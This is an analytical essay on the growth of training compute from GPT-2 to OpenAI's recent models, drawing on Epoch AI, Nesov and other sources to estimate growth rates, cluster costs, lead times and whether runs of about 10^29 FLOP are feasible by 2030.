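The first row shows much faster growth than the rest, whichever estimates are used. The plausible range for GPT-2 gives growth of 31 to 91 times a year for the first step, and the range for GPT-4 gives 3.2 to 5.9 times a year for the second. The second figure rises to about 6.5 if the interval ends in August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training. But that overstates the growth, because the interval still starts when OpenAI described GPT-3, which must have finished training some time earlier. The last row is the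 least certain, because Astra's compute may be anything from about the same as GPT-4.5's to nearly eight times as much, so the yearly growth could be as high as 3.8 times.

### Catching up with the largest runs

Training compute could grow so fast from GPT-2 to GPT-3 because GPT-2 was small for its time. In October 2017, sixteen months before GPT-2, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute" put AlphaGo Zero at 300,000 times the compute of AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. AlexNet took 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, so AlphaGo Zero took about 1,700, or 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-2 took about an eightieth as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and GPT-3 took about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI's language models therefore needed a factor of 80 out of the 165-fold increase just to match a run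 from 2017.

Epoch AI leaves AlphaGo Zero out of its preferred trend for the largest models because most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into simulating games to produce training data. The largest of the other runs OpenAI estimated was a translation system, at about 79 petaflop/s-days. That is 3.6 times GPT-2's compute but only about a fiftieth of GPT-3's, so by this comparison GPT-3 was a large jump for a language model.

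The jump could happen quickly mainly because enough chips already existed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes 500 large AI machines built since 2019. The leading one in January 2019, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2, was Summit, a US government system with 27,648 of Nvidia's V100 chips and a combined peak of about 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Summit could have done all of GPT-3's arithmetic in less than three days at 40 percent utilisation, or in just over five days at 20 percent.

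No such slack remained by the time of GPT-4.5. The leading system in early 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and a peak of 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Colossus would have needed more than eight years to train a model with a hundred times GPT-4.5's compute.

Money was equally easy to find for the first jump. GPT-2's training run used 32 devices for a week and cost about $43,000 at the price Karpathy used, $8 an hour per device. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* puts the cost of GPT-3's at $4.6 million, based on V100 rental prices. The cost grew about a hundredfold, but the increase was under $5 million. OpenAI had estimated in 2018 that the largest runs already used hardware worth millions of dollars.

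Epoch AI's data show the same catching-up across the field. A single trend line for the training compute of the ten largest language models at any given time rises about tenfold a year from June 2017 to May 2024. A line that bends around mid-2020, close to GPT-3's release, fits better, though the 90 percent range for the bend runs from April 2019 to December 2021. Compute grew about fivefold a year after the bend, so it must have grown faster than tenfold a year before it. Epoch suggests, without much confidence, that AI as a whole had gone through a similar phase earlier. Experiments were small compared with the available computing power until runs reached about 10^22 FLOP, when developers began to need large dedicated clusters. GPT-2 was below that threshold, and GPT-3 was about 30 times above it.

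The same episode ended a trend that OpenAI had made famous. OpenAI's analysis found that compute for the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year, mainly because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Most runs between 2012 and 2014 used only one to eight chips, so there was plenty of room to add more. Lyzhov's *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) points out that the growth stopped almost as soon as OpenAI described it. Compute for the largest run doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. GPT-3 used far more compute than GPT-2 but was only a small step up from AlphaGo Zero. Staying on the trend would have required a model trained with about 100 times GPT-3's compute by early 2021, at a cost of $200 million to $1.5 billion.

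### The pace at the frontier

Once language models had caught up with the largest AI systems, their training compute could grow only as fast as that of the largest systems. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI recommended a figure of four to five times a year for that growth. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 to 3.3 years. OpenAI's step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 fit this trend. Epoch's extrapolation from GPT-3 at these rates gives 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, a range that includes GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25.

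A more recent summary by Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent range of four to six. It lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 with about 24 times GPT-4's compute, a growth rate of nearly four times a year since GPT-4. OpenAI's largest runs have grown more slowly. Astra took 10 to 74 times GPT-4's compute, whereas growth of four or five times a year from GPT-4 would have reached 120 to 270 times by Astra's release.

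Pilz and colleagues separate the growth into its sources. In the leading machines, the number of chips grew 1.6-fold a year and the speed of each chip also grew 1.6-fold. Training runs themselves became 1.4 times longer each year. Over three years that makes:

4.1 (more chips) × 4.1 (faster chips) × 2.7 (longer runs) = 46

The rest of the hundredfold increase comes from two trends that those averages miss: companies' machines grew faster than the government machines in the same list, and developers moved to shorter number formats. With both included, the computing power behind the largest runs grew 3.4-fold a year, or 39-fold over three years. Runs also became 2.7 times longer, which brings the total increase to 108-fold.

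Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) turns these averages into particular clusters. The speeds are for 16-bit numbers, and the costs include buildings and networks as well as chips:

| Year | Cluster | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Cost | Training run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7 × 10^18 | not given | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10^20 | $4 to 5 billion | 3 × 10^26 |
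| 2026 | 400,000 Blackwell GPUs | 1 × 10^21 | $22 to 28 billion | 4 × 10^27 |
| 2028, if the trend holds | not specified | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion | 5 × 10^28 |

The first step increased cluster speed 14-fold, with 4.2 times as many chips, each 3.3 times as fast. The second increases it tenfold, with 4 times as many chips, each 2.5 times as fast. A hundredfold increase in cluster speed therefore takes almost four years and requires two new generations of chips and about 17 times as many chips.

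The 2026 row describes OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene before it was finished. Epoch AI tracks its growth in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Abilene had about 250,000 from December 2025 and 510,000 from late May 2026, with 1 million projected for November. At 2.5 H100s per Blackwell GPU, that is about 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 GPUs. OpenAI pretrained Astra on "more than 100,000" GPUs, about as many as the site held in the first months of the year. No model released in 2026 could have trained for three months on the full cluster.

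### From five million dollars to billions

Training costs have risen by similar multiples from one GPT model to the next, so the increases in dollars have grown. GPT-3's training run cost about $5 million, though Lyzhov's range goes up to $12 million. GPT-4's cost $63 million according to Patel and Wong, and GPT-4.5's cost a little under $500 million according to Epoch AI.

At GPT-4's price per FLOP, a run with a hundred times GPT-4's compute would cost $6.3 billion. Nesov uses Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.4-fold a year. Over four years, that growth cuts the cost by a factor of 3.8, to roughly $1.6 billion. The cost of the Abilene cluster gives a similar figure. A 90-day run there would do about 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP, or 150 times GPT-4's compute. If the $25 billion site lasts four years, 90 days account for about $1.5 billion of its cost.

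But someone has to pay the $25 billion first. A company could train GPT-3 on chips rented for a few weeks. Nobody has 400,000 of the newest GPUs available to rent, so the developer or its partners must build the cluster and then keep it in use after the training run, for the rest of its life.

In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, Scharre (2024) estimates that the cost of the largest training runs doubles about every ten months and that private companies can spend at most tens of billions of dollars per run. At that rate, costs starting from $1.6 billion would pass $20 billion in about three years. Scharre's projection therefore assumes that cost growth slows as costs near the limit, and it reaches 1,000 times GPT-4's compute in the late 2020s or early 2030s. If compute instead grew at a steady four to five times a year from GPT-4, it would reach that level between mid-2027 and early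 2028.

### Why longer runs help only up to a point

A developer short of chips could train for longer. Epoch AI finds that training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Longer runs have an economic limit, however, because a developer is stuck with the methods available when the run began, while a competitor who starts later can use better ones.

Suppose a developer wants the strongest possible model on a fixed date. A run of length L has to start L years before that date. If methods and hardware together improve at a continuous rate g, starting earlier costs a factor of e^(−gL), so the effective compute is proportional to

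L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes algorithms improve 3-fold a year and computing power per dollar improves 1.35-fold, for a combined 4.05-fold. That makes g = ln 4.05 = 1.4, so the best length is 1/1.4 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Uncertainty in the inputs gives a range of 6 to 14 months. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the best length falls to less than six months.

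The formula also shows that lengthening a run gains little even before the limit. Extending a run from 3 months to 8.6 gives 2.9 times as many operations, but only about 1.5 times as much effective compute on the chosen date, because the longer run started with older methods. The formula is somewhat too strict, since a developer can add new chips and change the training text during a run. It also leaves out the commercial cost of having no new model for most of a year.

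On Epoch AI's measured trend, the largest runs would reach this limit around May 2027. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a looser limit of one year and gets March 2029. It also estimates that training compute for the largest models, which has risen 4.8-fold a year, would have risen only 3.2-fold a year on the same hardware if runs had not grown longer. When runs stop getting longer, a hundredfold increase will take four years instead of three, unless developers make up the difference by adding chips faster.

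### Ordering chips, buildings and power in advance

Larger clusters also take longer to obtain. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a developer waits between planning a project and using the result, depending on how much computing hardware it needs:

| What the developer has to do | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
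| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 to 30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

A training run that cost as much as GPT-3's belongs in the first row, and Abilene belongs in the fourth. On average, a project takes about a year longer for each tenfold increase in investment. Construction at Abilene began about two years before its planned completion in 2026, so the decision to build it came before OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and saw how customers received it.

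Lead times slow growth more because investors prefer to expand one step at a time. They pay for one increase, see whether the resulting models earn money and then decide on the next, so the lead times add up. An investor certain of the returns could instead order a thousandfold expansion at once and wait five years for all of it. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that OpenAI's stock of computing hardware would reach a trillion dollars around 2030 if it kept growing 2.2-fold a year, and around 2035 with the delays from expanding in steps.

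The slowdown had not shown up by mid-2026. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build data centres that draw a gigawatt (about the output of a nuclear reactor) in two years or less, at or below the low end of its earlier estimate. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months. Part of the speed comes from exceptional projects such as the first stage of xAI's Colossus, which was built in 122 days when a year or two is normal. Lead times also don't fully determine the size of training runs, because Epoch's argument is about a company's total computing power, and a developer can still enlarge its biggest run for a year or two by giving it a larger share of that total.

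### Whether 10,000 times GPT-4 is possible by 2030

The hundredfold convention implies about 2.1 × 10^29 FLOP for GPT-6. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concluded that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, which is almost exactly the same amount. The study examined four possible limits and estimated the largest run that each would allow:

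| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electrical power, spread over several regions | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Production of chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data, including images and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

The last limit exists because training has to finish one batch of text before it starts the next, and larger models need more steps in sequence for each batch. Adding chips shortens the steps only up to a point. Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Its calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI assumed chips 4 times as energy-efficient, a factor of 2 from 8-bit arithmetic and a run 3 times as long, which together reduce the power needed by a factor of 24. The larger run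 would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI thought the largest single campuses would likely have 1 to 5 gigawatts, so a run of this size would have to use several sites or last most of a year.

Epoch AI updated the forecast in September 2025 in *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned. *AI in 2030* projects about 10^29 FLOP by 2030 if trends continue. That is half the earlier figure, a small difference for a forecast of this kind. Epoch was more cautious this time about longer runs and expected most of the growth to come from additional chips. It saw no technical obstacle before 2030 and considered investors' willingness to pay the largest uncertainty.

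Pilz and colleagues extrapolate trends in supercomputers rather than in training runs. They project that a leading system in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. At 40 percent utilisation, that system would take ten months to do 2.1 × 10^29 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, or five months with 8-bit numbers. Even if everything goes to plan, a GPT-6 trained with the compute the convention calls for would finish training around the end of 2030 and reach users in 2031.

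Reaching 2.1 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030 is feasible but not necessarily likely. From the middle of Astra's range, OpenAI's training compute would have to grow 3.9-fold a year, compared with about 2.6-fold from GPT-4 to Astra. Nesov doubts that the money will be available. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the cost of a cluster that keeps to the trend at $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which would probably require AI to be an enormous commercial success by then.

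If spending stops rising, growth falls back to the rate at which hardware gets cheaper. Nesov puts this at 1.4-fold a year and calculates that repeating the growth of 2022 to 2028 would take until about 2050. A commenter on the post thinks this too pessimistic, because chip factories would keep expanding and Nvidia's large profit margins would shrink, and proposes 1.56-fold a year. Nesov replies that lower margins would save less than three of the 22 years. The next table shows what each rate means for a hundredfold:

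| What grows at this rate | Growth per year | Time for a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Largest language-model runs since 2020 | 5 times | 2.9 years |
| The same, if runs stop getting longer | 3.2 times | 4 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold worldwide since 2024 | 2.5 times | 5 years |
| Clusters under flat spending, the commenter's estimate | 1.56 times | 10 years |
| Clusters under flat spending, Nesov's estimate | 1.4 times | 14 years |

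The rate in the third row comes from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, as of October 2026. It applies once the leading companies use most of the world's AI chips and can grow only as fast as chip production does. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20 percent and keeps growing by a third each year, it will reach about 80 percent within five years. Investment in AI chips and data centres is already approaching a trillion dollars a year, so Epoch doubts that world production could speed up to match their growth without dramatic changes in the economy.

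### Short supply or other priorities

OpenAI's slow growth since GPT-4 could mean that it lacked the chips for a hundredfold, or that it had them and used them for something else. Epoch AI's estimates of the company's total computing power, which it calls more tentative than its usual data, allow a rough test. A run with a hundred times GPT-4's compute, at 40 percent utilisation over 90 days, needs about 680,000 H100s:

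| End of year | OpenAI's computing power (H100-equivalents) | Share needed for a hundred times GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100,000 | 680 percent |
| 2024 | 400,000 | 170 percent |
| 2025 | 1.7 million | 40 percent |
| 2026, if it grows fourfold again | 6.8 million | 10 percent |

Limited compute explains the delay through the end of 2024. Even with 8-bit arithmetic, a hundredfold larger training run would have taken 85 percent of the company's compute for 2024, which it could not have spared while serving hundreds of millions of users.

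By early 2026, a shortage of chips was a weaker explanation for the slower pace. Astra's 100,000 GPUs, equivalent to 250,000 H100s, were about 15 percent of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 and a smaller share by the following summer. GPT-4.5's run used the equivalent of 68,000 H100s for 90 days, equal to two thirds of the company's computing power at the end of 2023 and a sixth at the end of 2024. OpenAI's total computing power grew 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, while its largest training run grew perhaps 2.7-fold from GPT-4.5 to Astra. Most of the new capacity went to users, experiments and post-training.

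A company can put less than its total computing power into one run, however, because its chips are in many places. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, but with great difficulty. At the end of 2025, none of the sites that Epoch AI lists for OpenAI had 680,000 H100-equivalents. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Atlanta, had about 370,000, and OpenAI shares it with Microsoft. Epoch projected that Fairwater would pass that number in June 2026 and Abilene in November. A hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would therefore have required training Astra across several sites with 40 percent of the company's computing power, which would explain why OpenAI preferred a smaller run.

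Across the industry, both companies' priorities and the supply of hardware have limited the size of training runs. Pilz and colleagues find that, from 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned machines consistently had about ten times the computing power that the largest training runs needed. Developers evidently never used all the hardware that existed, so the share they gave to one run looks like a choice. But that share hardly changed, so the runs grew at about the same rate as the machines, which was limited by the supply of chips, buildings and power. *AI in 2030* estimates that a single frontier run uses about 2.5 percent of the world's installed capacity while it lasts. A developer could therefore still exceed the trend for a while by concentrating its chips, though OpenAI has done the opposite since GPT-4.5.

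With 400,000 Blackwell GPUs at 40 percent utilisation, the Abilene site will soon be able to do a hundred times GPT-4's training compute in about 60 days of 16-bit arithmetic. If OpenAI chooses to use the whole site for one pretraining run, the resulting model could appear in 2027, about four years after GPT-4.
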